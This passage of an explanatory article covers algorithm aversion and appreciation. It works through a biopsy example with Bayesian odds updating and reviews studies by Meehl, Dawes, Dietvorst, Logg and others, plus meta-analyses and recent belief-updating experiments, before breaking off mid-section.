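# Algorithm aversion, and how overriding an algorithm can keep a person from learning that it is more accurate

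## The decision maker, the algorithm and the right to override

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecast over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is more accurate. An algorithm here is any fixed rule or trained model that turns information about a case into a prediction or recommendation, whether a clerk works it out on paper or a computer runs it. Researchers have compared such rules with expert judgment since the 1920s, and the rules have mostly done as well as the experts or better. Many people still prefer the human forecast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reported experiments where people became less willing to use a model after seeing it err.

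At work, a professional often sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision in each case. She can go on overruling a better algorithm for years. She may misjudge the algorithm's record even though she can see it, or her own decisions may stop the record from forming, because some outcomes come to light only if she acts. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of the second possibility, using the example of a doctor deciding on biopsies.

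### A doctor decides on biopsies

A doctor examines a patient with a suspicious finding and forms an impression. An algorithm processes the same patient's file and recommends for or against a biopsy. The doctor is the decision maker. She may see the recommendation, and she has the final say. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, either ordering a biopsy the algorithm recommended against or sending home a patient it flagged.

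Suppose she sees 1,000 such patients, of whom 100 have cancer. The base rate, the share of all cases in which acting is right, is then 10%. Two measures describe how well a person or an algorithm sorts the patients. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases (here, cancers) that are flagged, and specificity is the share of negative cases (here, healthy patients) that are cleared. The doctor does not know how good her algorithm is, so the table shows two possibilities, with illustrative numbers.

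| | Doctor | Algorithm, if better | Algorithm, if worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Cancers flagged, of 100 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy patients flagged, of 900 | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Chance of cancer after a flag | 31% | 50% | 21% |
| Chance of cancer after an all-clear | 2.7% | 1.2% | 4.5% |

Even the better algorithm's flags in this table are false alarms half the time (90 out of 180), because the base rate is low, with nine healthy patients for every sick one. A doctor who biopsies every patient it flags will get a benign result half the time, and will need to do some arithmetic to recognise that the algorithm is performing well.

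She also needs an action threshold, the probability of a true positive above which she acts. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. Suppose a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a needless biopsy, and count the harm of a needless biopsy as 1. At probability *p*, the expected harm is then 7*p* from doing nothing and 1 − *p* from a biopsy, so the biopsy is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/8, or 12.5%.

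When the doctor and the algorithm agree, the threshold determines the right decision. When they disagree, the right decision also depends on which algorithm she has. Assume that, among patients with the same true condition, her errors and the algorithm's are independent. If she suspects cancer and the algorithm clears the patient, the probability of cancer is 4.7% with the better algorithm and 16% with the worse one. If she sees nothing and the algorithm flags the patient, the probability is 20% with the better algorithm and 6.1% with the worse one. The threshold lies between the two probabilities in both cases, so overriding the algorithm is sensible if she has the worse one.

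### The record of experts against formulas

The main reason to take seriously the idea that the algorithm might be better than the decision maker is a long run of studies, which psychologists call the controversy over clinical and statistical prediction. In clinical prediction a person combines the information in her head, and in statistical prediction a formula combines it.

Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they know of between human judgment and mechanical prediction, from 1928, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. For each of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 unweighted factors favored success on parole. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting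 who would fail.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing the available studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his conclusion that in all but one of the 16 to 20 studies (the count depends on the standards for inclusion), the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later wrote that even the exception should have counted as a tie. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, that the clinicians' skill was often unknown, and that some formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same group whose outcomes they then predicted.

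In one study in the book that bears directly on overriding, Melton had fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than a formula with two variables, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counsellors knew the formula's forecast before making their own, they tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, but the difference was of borderline significance, so this is only weak evidence. Access to the formula's table did help the poor predictors among the counsellors, who caught up with the good ones.

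Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined how crude a formula could be and still predict better than people. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. A weighted sum of test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, and the same three numbers with equal weights reached 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but Dawes found a gap in the same direction across the literature. He argued that people are good at picking out and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. In an example close to the running case, expert doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of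 each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had coded did.

The most thorough count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. An earlier tally of the same literature by Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies favouring the formula, 64 approximate ties and 8 favouring the clinician. To count as favouring either side, a study had to show a difference about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The clinicians usually had all the information used in the formula and more, so it is hard to attribute the result to a lack of information. The 8 exceptions had nothing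 obvious in common, so nobody could tell clinicians in advance which kinds of task they would do better than the formula.

### What "more accurate on average" leaves open

A doctor who has read all this should probably start out leaning towards the algorithm. But nearly half of those studies were ties, and none of them tested her algorithm on her patients, so she can't tell from them whether it is more accurate than she is.

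A better average also doesn't mean that the algorithm is right about any particular patient. The better algorithm in the table disagrees with the doctor about 260 of the 1,000 patients. It is right about 180 of them, and she is right about the other 80. She can therefore look back over a career of overrides and find plenty of patients for whom she was right and the algorithm was wrong, even if overriding it every time did more harm than good.

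Some clinicians go further and conclude that averages have no bearing on a unique individual. Grove and Meehl answer with a thought experiment. A dictator forces you to play Russian roulette once, and you may choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. The odds clearly matter even though you will play only once. The average is the best guide to a single case unless the decision maker knows something that sets the case apart. She may know, for instance, that the scan was blurred. Grove and Meehl concede that choosing the reference class is a real problem, because the same patient belongs to many groups with different success rates.

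They do not accept that one can avoid the choice by "using both" methods. An admissions committee can't both admit and reject an applicant, and the doctor can't both take the biopsy and skip it. They suggest that a clinician who believes she is one of the rare people who beat the formula have somebody tally her hits and misses, then look at the result after a few hundred cases. This is good advice as long as every prediction can eventually be scored, but the doctor may never learn whether she was right to send a patient home.

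### Updating a belief about the algorithm

Keeping score can be made exact. The doctor has two hypotheses, "the algorithm is better than I am" and "it is worse", with the accuracies in the table. It is easiest to express her belief as odds, the probability of "better" divided by the probability of "worse". A belief of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

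The likelihood ratio is the probability of what she has just observed if the algorithm is better, divided by its probability if the algorithm is worse.

Say she starts at even odds that the algorithm is the better one. It recommends a biopsy, she performs it, and the laboratory finds cancer. The better algorithm flags 90% of cancers and the worse one 70%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.29, which raises her probability from 50% to 56%.

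With the next patient the algorithm again recommends a biopsy, and this time the tissue is benign. The better algorithm flags 10% of healthy patients and the worse one 30%, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3. Her odds that she is using the better algorithm drop to 0.43, which is a probability of 30%.

After one correct call and one error, she is much less confident in the algorithm than when she started, even though she has reasoned correctly. Both the better and the worse algorithm are often right, so a correct call is weak evidence, but the worse one is three times as likely to make an error. Someone who loses faith after a single mistake therefore does not necessarily have an aversion to algorithms. Bayes' rule prescribes some loss of faith, and the question is whether people lose more than that.

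Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying a long string of ratios. The natural log of 1.29 is 0.25, the log of 1/3 is −1.10, and even odds have a log of 0. After the two patients, her total is 0 + 0.25 − 1.10 = −0.85. The order of the cases makes no difference. It takes five correct calls to make up for one error. De Véricourt and Gurkan describe their doctor's belief this way, as L<sub>t</sub> = L<sub>t−1</sub> + R<sub>t</sub>, where L is the log of the odds and R is the log of the likelihood ratio from the latest case.

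The running total also shows how fast she could learn if she found out whether each patient had cancer, including the patients nobody flagged. (With these numbers, a correct all-clear counts as much as a correct flag, and a missed cancer as much as a false alarm.) The better algorithm is correct nine times in ten, so the total would rise by an average of 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 1.10, or about 0.12 per patient. At that rate, about 25 patients would take her from even odds to 95% confidence. With the worse algorithm, the total would fall by about 0.15 per patient. A few dozen complete cases would usually be enough, so it is puzzling that anyone could stay wrong for years.

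### Dislike, misjudgement and missing evidence

If three doctors each overrode a more accurate algorithm in the same cases, a hospital manager looking at the logs could not tell them apart.

One of them dislikes following an algorithm, even though she may know precisely how accurate it is. Pollock lists the reasons that Meehl gave in 1986 for his colleagues' resistance, and several are not beliefs about accuracy: fear for their jobs, a professional self-image built on making such judgments, and the feeling that using an equation means treating a patient as an object. In the terms used above, her running total is correct, but she dislikes doing what it implies.

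Another has seen every outcome and misjudges the record. She adds the wrong numbers. Suppose she gives correct calls their proper weight but treats each error as ten times likelier from a worse algorithm, when three times is right. Then an error costs 2.30 instead of 1.10, and her total drifts slightly downward although the algorithm is better and the evidence is complete. (It takes a distortion of about that size, with these accuracies, to reverse the direction of learning. Milder ones only slow it down.)

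The remaining doctor adds the right numbers but has too few of them, because she never sees the outcomes that would correct her. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a case she does not check does not change her total. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), the announcement of the paper by his business school, ESMT Berlin, de Véricourt said that people usually attribute systematic overriding to mistrust, but that it may instead come from a failure to learn.

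The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A doctor who misjudges the algorithm's record needs help reading it, perhaps by seeing her own errors beside the algorithm's on the same patients. Seeing more outcomes would not help her, and if she overweights the algorithm's errors badly enough, it would make her trust the algorithm even less. A doctor who lacks evidence needs outcomes that her ordinary practice doesn't produce, such as follow-up on patients she sent home, and changing how the record is displayed can't supply them. Neither remedy does much for a doctor who simply dislikes the algorithm. One could begin to tell the three apart by asking each doctor how accurate she thinks the algorithm is, then finding out how many of its recommendations she has seen tested.

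Real doctors can have all of these at once, and one can lead to another. A doctor who dislikes the algorithm and overrides it early may never see the outcomes that would have changed her mind. They are easier to separate in a laboratory, where an experimenter can show people every outcome so that no evidence is missing.

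## The experiments that established algorithm aversion, and those that found the opposite

Dietvorst and colleagues gave people such a record in their Study 1, in which 361 people in a university laboratory played an MBA admissions officer. For each applicant, they saw eight facts from a real application, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast the student's later success as a percentile among classmates. Success was an equal mix of grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. The participants also learned that the admissions office had an algorithm, which analysts had built from data on hundreds of past students using the same eight facts.

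The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 90. The first group made 15 practice forecasts, and after each one they saw their own forecast, the algorithm's forecast and the student's true percentile. The second group also practised, but saw only their own forecasts and the true percentiles. The third group made no forecasts, but saw the algorithm's 15 forecasts and the true percentiles. The control group skipped this stage.

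All participants then decided in advance whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's would count for all 10 official forecasts. Each official forecast earned $1 if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The algorithm did better than the participants in every group. On the official forecasts, it was off by 22.1 percentiles on average, compared with 26.6 for the participants, and relying on it would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. On this task, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts.

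People who had watched the algorithm forecast still mostly bet on the human. Judging by the test statistic, the share choosing the algorithm was about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both the algorithm's and the human's records than among those who had never seen the algorithm forecast. People who had seen their own mistakes were not significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

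After the official forecasts, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. They also estimated how often each one's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the truth (a "hit" in the table). The bottom row shows the actual hit rates, calculated from the average bonuses.

| Study 1 group | Confidence in algorithm | Confidence in self | Expected hits, algorithm | Expected hits, self |
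|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw neither record | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Saw own record only | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| Saw algorithm's record only | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Saw both records | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |
| Actual hit rate | | | 18% | 14% |

Much of the loss of confidence in the algorithm was justified. People who had never seen it forecast expected it to be right nearly half the time, but it was right less than a fifth of the time, so seeing it forecast made people's estimates of its accuracy more realistic. Those who saw only the algorithm's record had no feedback on their own forecasts, so they might reasonably have concluded that it was worse than they had hoped and that they could hardly do worse themselves.

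The choice made by the group that saw both records is harder to justify. On average, they still expected the algorithm to be accurate more often than they would be, and they were about equally confident in both, but most chose their own forecasts. Across all five studies in the paper, most people who were equally confident in the algorithm and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the algorithm forecast. People seem to choose the algorithm only when they are clearly more confident in it. However, participants gave these ratings after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it.

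### What the other four studies ruled out

The small size of the algorithm's lead in Study 1 may partly explain why some people chose their own forecasts over it after 15 practice rounds. Of the 90 people who saw both records, 29 did not see the algorithm finish with the smaller average error, so they had some reason to back themselves. But the other 61 did, and they were still roughly 33 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm than people who had never seen it forecast.

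Studies 3a and 3b address the objection more directly, using a task in which the algorithm was much more accurate than people. Online participants estimated where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population rank and number of major airports. The algorithm was off by about 4 ranks on average and the participants by more than 8. Those who practised did so on 10 states, then chose whether their own forecast or the algorithm's would count as their single official forecast, which paid $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

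The table compares the five studies. Its last column shows the gap between people who saw both records and people who never saw the algorithm forecast. These gaps are approximate because they were calculated from test statistics.

| Study | Task | Alternative to the algorithm | Participants | Saw algorithm ahead, of those who saw both records | Fall in share choosing algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
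| 1 | MBA students | Oneself | 361 | 61 of 90 | 40 points |
| 2 | MBA students | Oneself | 206 | 165 of 206 | No comparison group |
| 3a | Airline passengers | Oneself | 410 | 92 of 99 | 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | Oneself | 1,036 | 232 of 257 | 15 points |
| 4 | MBA students | Another participant | 354 | 60 of 89 | 24 points |

The effect is much smaller, but still present, when the algorithm makes half the error and nine people in ten have seen it do better. This suggests that people respond to a large difference in accuracy, but not enough, though the comparison is weak evidence because the tasks also differed in other ways. The evidence from 3a alone is also thin, because the fall among participants who saw the algorithm do better was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues had seen some weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they ran 3b,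 with the same procedure and a sample two and a half times as large, to make sure that the 3a result was not due to chance. In 3b the fall among those who saw the algorithm do better was significant (p = 0.002).

Study 2 tested whether the payment rule was responsible. All participants saw both records and knew during practice how the bonus would work. Some earned money for forecasts within 5 percentiles, some for forecasts within 20, and some according to their average error. The aversion appeared under all three rules. It was strongest under the lenient 20-percentile rule, where people were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 under the other rules) but no more confident in the algorithm. An easy target seems to make people think they can forecast well enough without the algorithm.

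In Study 4, each participant saw the practice record of somebody from Study 1 and chose between that stranger and the algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were still less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts can't fully explain the aversion. It may explain part of it, because people were more willing to choose the algorithm over a stranger than over themselves.

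Participants who saw both records learned the true outcome after every practice case, whatever anyone had forecast, and most of them saw the algorithm do better. A lack of evidence therefore can't explain why they chose the worse forecaster. They either misjudged the record or disliked what it implied, and there is some sign of both in their ratings. Lower confidence in the algorithm accounted for part of the effect of seeing it forecast, but people who had seen it forecast were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when their stated confidence was the same.

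The studies don't show whether the aversion would last. Each participant chose only once whether to rely on the algorithm, for either one forecast or 10, and got no feedback during the official rounds. Nobody could rely on their own forecasts, see the algorithm do better, and then switch. A doctor who decides on biopsies makes this choice again with every patient, but these results are evidence only about her first serious choice after a short trial.

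### Why errors put people off

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a systematic review by Burton and colleagues (2020), which listed five drivers of algorithm aversion: false expectations, a lack of perceived control, a poor fit with how people think, a lack of incentives, and different ideas of what counts as rational. These are categories more than tested mechanisms. However, an experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecast even slightly, which gives some support to lack of perceived control as a driver.

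In Study 3b of the 2015 paper, people who had seen no forecasts overestimated both the algorithm and themselves. They expected the algorithm to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17 perfectly, but the true figures were about 6 and 2. Participants also thought that people were better than the algorithm at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That may well be true when the algorithm is a fixed formula, but it was no reason for participants to choose their own forecasts here, because the official rounds gave them no feedback to learn from.

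Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed a more precise account and tested it in nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argued that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that adding a small error to a perfect forecast increases dissatisfaction more than adding the same amount to a bad one. Suppose that dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then causes 2 units of dissatisfaction. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes only about 1.6 units on average. Anyone with these preferences would choose the person, even knowing that she is less accurate on average.

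The same curve implies that people will be least willing to use algorithms in unpredictable fields. On the square-root scale, cutting an error from 3 to 1 lowers it by 0.73 units, while cutting it from 23 to 21 lowers it by only 0.21. When everyone's errors are large, a better average makes little difference to people, and the chance of happening to be exactly right matters more. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. In one experiment described by Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, participants would pay more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings but a smaller chance of perfection.

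Dietvorst's later, sole-authored paper, *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (2025), gives evidence of the underlying preference. Across 16 studies, Dietvorst found that people tend to forecast the most likely outcome, even where a different forecast would have a smaller expected error. He describes the forecaster's problem as choosing the number that minimises her expected penalty, which is the sum of *P*(*e*) × *p*(*e*) over all possible errors *e*, where *P* is the penalty she attaches to an error and *p* is its probability. In his example, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with a mean of 3.2, a median of 4, and 5 as the most likely value. A forecaster should choose 3.2 if she penalises squared errors, 4 if she penalises absolute errors, and 5 if she only wants to be exactly right.

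The 2015 results don't fit this account well. It works best if people think they are likelier than the algorithm to make a perfect forecast, and according to Chicago Booth this belief did matter in the later experiments. But in Study 3b all four groups thought the algorithm was likelier to be perfect. Among the individuals who thought so, 63% chose the algorithm if they had not seen it forecast and 55% if they had. A preference for perfect forecasts should have led all of them to choose the algorithm, and it can't explain why fewer did so after seeing it forecast.

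Diminishing sensitivity also doesn't fit the doctor's case well. A biopsy decision is either right or wrong, with no near misses, so her chance of being exactly right is her accuracy. If the algorithm is right more often than she is, someone who cares only about being right should follow it. Diminishing sensitivity is more relevant to people who forecast quantities, such as a manager predicting next quarter's demand.

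Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. Trust also changes when people come to see a task as more or less subjective. In a study that Boston University summarises, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for an algorithm's dating advice when the ad presented quantitative data as the best way to choose a partner.

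Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) suggest in *Let the Machine Decide*, a short account of their own research, that consumers often expect algorithms to be less effective at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. If so, people hold this belief about accuracy before seeing how an algorithm performs, which could explain why someone never tries one for a certain job. But it can't explain why people in the 2015 studies were willing to use an algorithm and then changed their minds after watching it work.

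### Algorithm appreciation

In 2019 a group of researchers reported something close to the opposite. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people a piece of advice and varied only its stated source. In one experiment 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then read that the estimate was 163 pounds, which was one pound short of the truth, and could revise their guess. Half of them read that this figure came from an algorithm and the other half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm was a simple average.)

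The researchers measured the weight that each person put on the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice when it supposedly came from an algorithm, and 30% when it supposedly came from people. For example, someone who first guesses 143 pounds and moves to 152 after reading advice of 163 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, giving the advice a weight of 45%.

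People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people in matters of taste. The average weights were 37% and 21% when 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, and 38% and 26% when 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date. These results seem to conflict with the finding of Castelo and colleagues that people distrust algorithms on subjective tasks. A possible reason is that the human advice came from a crowd of strangers rather than a friend or an expert, and people put little weight on strangers' opinions about romance.

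Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, but the participants had given it 11 points less.

### Whether the two findings conflict

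In one experiment, Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 studies, without practice rounds or feedback. Of those choosing between the algorithm's forecast and another participant's, 88% picked the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's forecast and their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), so the difference of 22 percentage points seems to come from people having more confidence in themselves than in other participants.

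Like the control group in 2015, these people had read that experienced analysts built the algorithm, and they had never seen it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 participants also preferred the algorithm or were indifferent at that stage. So both teams found that people are fairly happy to rely on an algorithm before they see it make a mistake. The 2015 paper is about what happens after they do, although Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers often cite it as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

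Prahl and Van Swol (2017) used something close to the advice-taking method with feedback, and *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites them for the finding that people rely less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. But Logg and colleagues mention an older experiment by Dijkstra (1999) in which people still preferred a computer system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

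Appreciation and aversion are also judged by different standards, so the same person can show both. Appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person. Aversion depends on which forecast is more accurate. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of their 671 participants that the advice came from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people, and told the others that it came from one person picked at random from those 314. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34% and the single person's 24%, so they showed appreciation. But the best weight for one stranger's guess is about 50%, and the best weight for an average of 314 guesses is close to 100%. Participants fell short by about 26 points with the stranger and 66 with the algorithm. Judged by accuracy, they missed most of the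 improvement the algorithm could have given them, and anyone checking their final answers would find many that were worse because they had overridden it.

Professionals may make worse use of an algorithm's advice than amateurs do. Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, using the weight-guessing task and three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the amateurs'. This looks more like confidence in their own judgment than a dislike of algorithms, but the effect on people who have to live with their decisions is much the same.

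The doctor resembles the people in the aversion experiments more than those in the appreciation experiments. She is an expert, the alternative to the algorithm is her own judgment, and she will see the algorithm make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than she is. Each of these lowers reliance on the algorithm in at least one of the experiments. Logg and colleagues counter that people often have to decide whether to trust an algorithm without seeing how accurate it is, as in hiring, where an employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

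### Where the average effect stands

*Descriptive Statistics*, an undated statistical report, pools 440 effects from 172 studies published between 2002 and 2023, with about 76,000 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to an algorithm than to a human, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29). At that difference, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an algorithm about 56% of the time.

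The effects vary so widely around the average that it is unsurprising that one team found aversion and another found appreciation. The report's prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from 1.20 standard deviations against the algorithm to 0.78 in its favour. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of settings would show a preference for the algorithm.

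The average effect has also shrunk, from 0.42 against the algorithm in 2015–2019 studies to 0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. People's feelings about algorithms changed the most, from 0.60 against to 0.17. Their opinions of algorithms went from 0.31 against to about zero, but a bias of 0.19 remained in their behavior. The newer studies may have used different tasks or better algorithms, so the decline doesn't prove that any given person has become more trusting.

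The average bias depended a good deal on whom the algorithm was compared with. It was 0.27 in favour of a human expert but zero when the human was a non-expert, which fits the guess that people more readily choose an algorithm when the alternative is a stranger. The type of task mattered less than the work of Castelo and colleagues suggests. The bias was 0.26 for subjective tasks and 0.19 for objective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

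A separate meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, sorts decisions by how capable the algorithm seems compared with people and how much the decision seems to call for personal treatment. With outliers removed, people preferred the algorithm by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unimportant. In the other three combinations, they preferred the human by 0.36 to 0.47. The preference for humans was 0.43 where the algorithm seemed capable but personal treatment seemed important, and medicine could well be such a field. How analytical or emotional a decision was did not significantly predict when people would prefer the algorithm.

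In the past two years, researchers reviewing this literature have mostly stopped asking whether people are averse to algorithms in general. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people underuse good algorithms in some settings and rely too much on bad ones in others, with no general tendency to distrust or defer to them. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a modest overall benefit (effect size 0.23).

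Most of this literature does not test algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because it does not establish that the algorithm is the better forecaster. Of the 440 effects in *Descriptive Statistics*, 275 have no entry comparing the algorithm's performance with the human's, and only 35 come from comparisons where the algorithm was superior. The average bias in those 35 was 0.11 against the algorithm, too small to distinguish from zero. Only 67 of the 440 effects are measures of behaviour, and only 52 come from studies that gave participants a real incentive to choose well. The 2015 experiments were unusual in combining a superior algorithm, a real choice and money at stake.

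## How people misread an algorithm's record when they can see it

Suppose the hospital follows up every patient, including those the doctor sent home, so that she eventually has the complete record. She may still think she is the better judge long after the few dozen cases that should have been enough to show her that the algorithm is more accurate. She could be learning too little from each case, misunderstanding how algorithms succeed and fail, or overrating herself. Slow learning only delays the correction, but the other two faults can keep her wrong permanently.

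### Slow learning

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how fast people learn about an algorithm when they see every outcome. In the experiment, 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant that spotted grammatical errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and in each round participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. Either way, they then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

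How far a belief should move depends on how firmly the person holds it, so the researchers asked about that too. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who starts at 60%, and would go up to 64% or down to 54%, is treating her starting belief as if nine earlier cases stood behind it. Bayes' rule then gives the size of each step:

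step = (outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *n* is the number of imaginary earlier cases, and *t* is the number of real outcomes so far. On average, people moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as this formula prescribes. Other ways of handling inconsistent answers to the opening questions gave figures of 47% to 49%.

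In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the data behind this average and found that 67% of reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. The reports that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Picking out only the changes makes people look more responsive than they are, so this doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it. But the people whose answers never changed in all 30 rounds ended up with beliefs about 30 percentage points from the truth, compared with 21 for everyone else, although both groups had started about equally far off.

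An example shows how much delay this could cause. Suppose a decision maker knows she is right 70% of the time. The algorithm is right 80% of the time, but she initially believes it is right only 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen ten cases. If she follows Bayes' rule, her estimate of the algorithm will on average pass 70% after 10 cases, and she will start following it. If she moves her estimate only half as far in each case, she will need about 31. The delay grows for higher estimates because each new case changes her estimate less. Reaching 75% takes 30 cases if she follows Bayes' rule and about 150 if she moves half as far.

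She does get there, though, as long as she keeps responding to the gap between what she sees and what she currently believes. In the reanalysis, a bigger gap made people more likely to change their stated belief, and when they changed it, the gap predicted how far they moved. Ten rounds per task are too few to show where beliefs would finally settle. (Someone who took exactly half of every step an ideal learner takes, and ignored the gap that remained, would stop halfway.)

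The more slowly a person learns how accurate an algorithm is, the more her starting belief matters, and part of that belief may carry over from an earlier task. Participants who finished one task with a belief about the assistant's accuracy that was 10 points higher started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next. Participants had no way of knowing that, and it seems reasonable to judge a system partly by how it did on its last task. Still, a doctor whose hospital software has a poor scheduling tool could start out with too low an opinion of its cancer detector.

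Telling people how accurate an algorithm is might spare them the slow process of learning it for themselves. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 participants to judge from photographs whether each of 160 people was over 21. Participants gave a probability that the person was, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and could then revise their answer before going straight on to the next face. The researchers told half the participants that the algorithm was right about 76% of the time and did better than most people.

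Participants were right 61.8% of the time on their own and 66.2% after seeing the algorithm's recommendation, while the algorithm was right 76.3% of the time. Even with its advice, 91% of participants were less accurate than the algorithm. Those who had been told the algorithm's overall accuracy used its advice in much the same way as the others and did no better. When the researchers asked at the end how often the algorithm had been right, the informed group said 68% on average, compared with 67% for the others.

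### Expecting the algorithm to fail where people fail

People judging a colleague usually allow for how hard the task was. Say a good doctor misses 1% of obvious tumours and 30% of faint ones, while a poor doctor misses 10% of the obvious ones and 70% of the faint ones. A missed obvious tumour is ten times as likely to come from the poor doctor as from the good one, but a missed faint one is only 2.3 times as likely. So it makes sense to think much less of a doctor who misses something obvious. This reasoning fails for an algorithm if its mistakes have little to do with what people find difficult.

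Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. In their model, people think that a single ability determines how well the algorithm does on every task, and they judge each task's difficulty for the algorithm as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the algorithm

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

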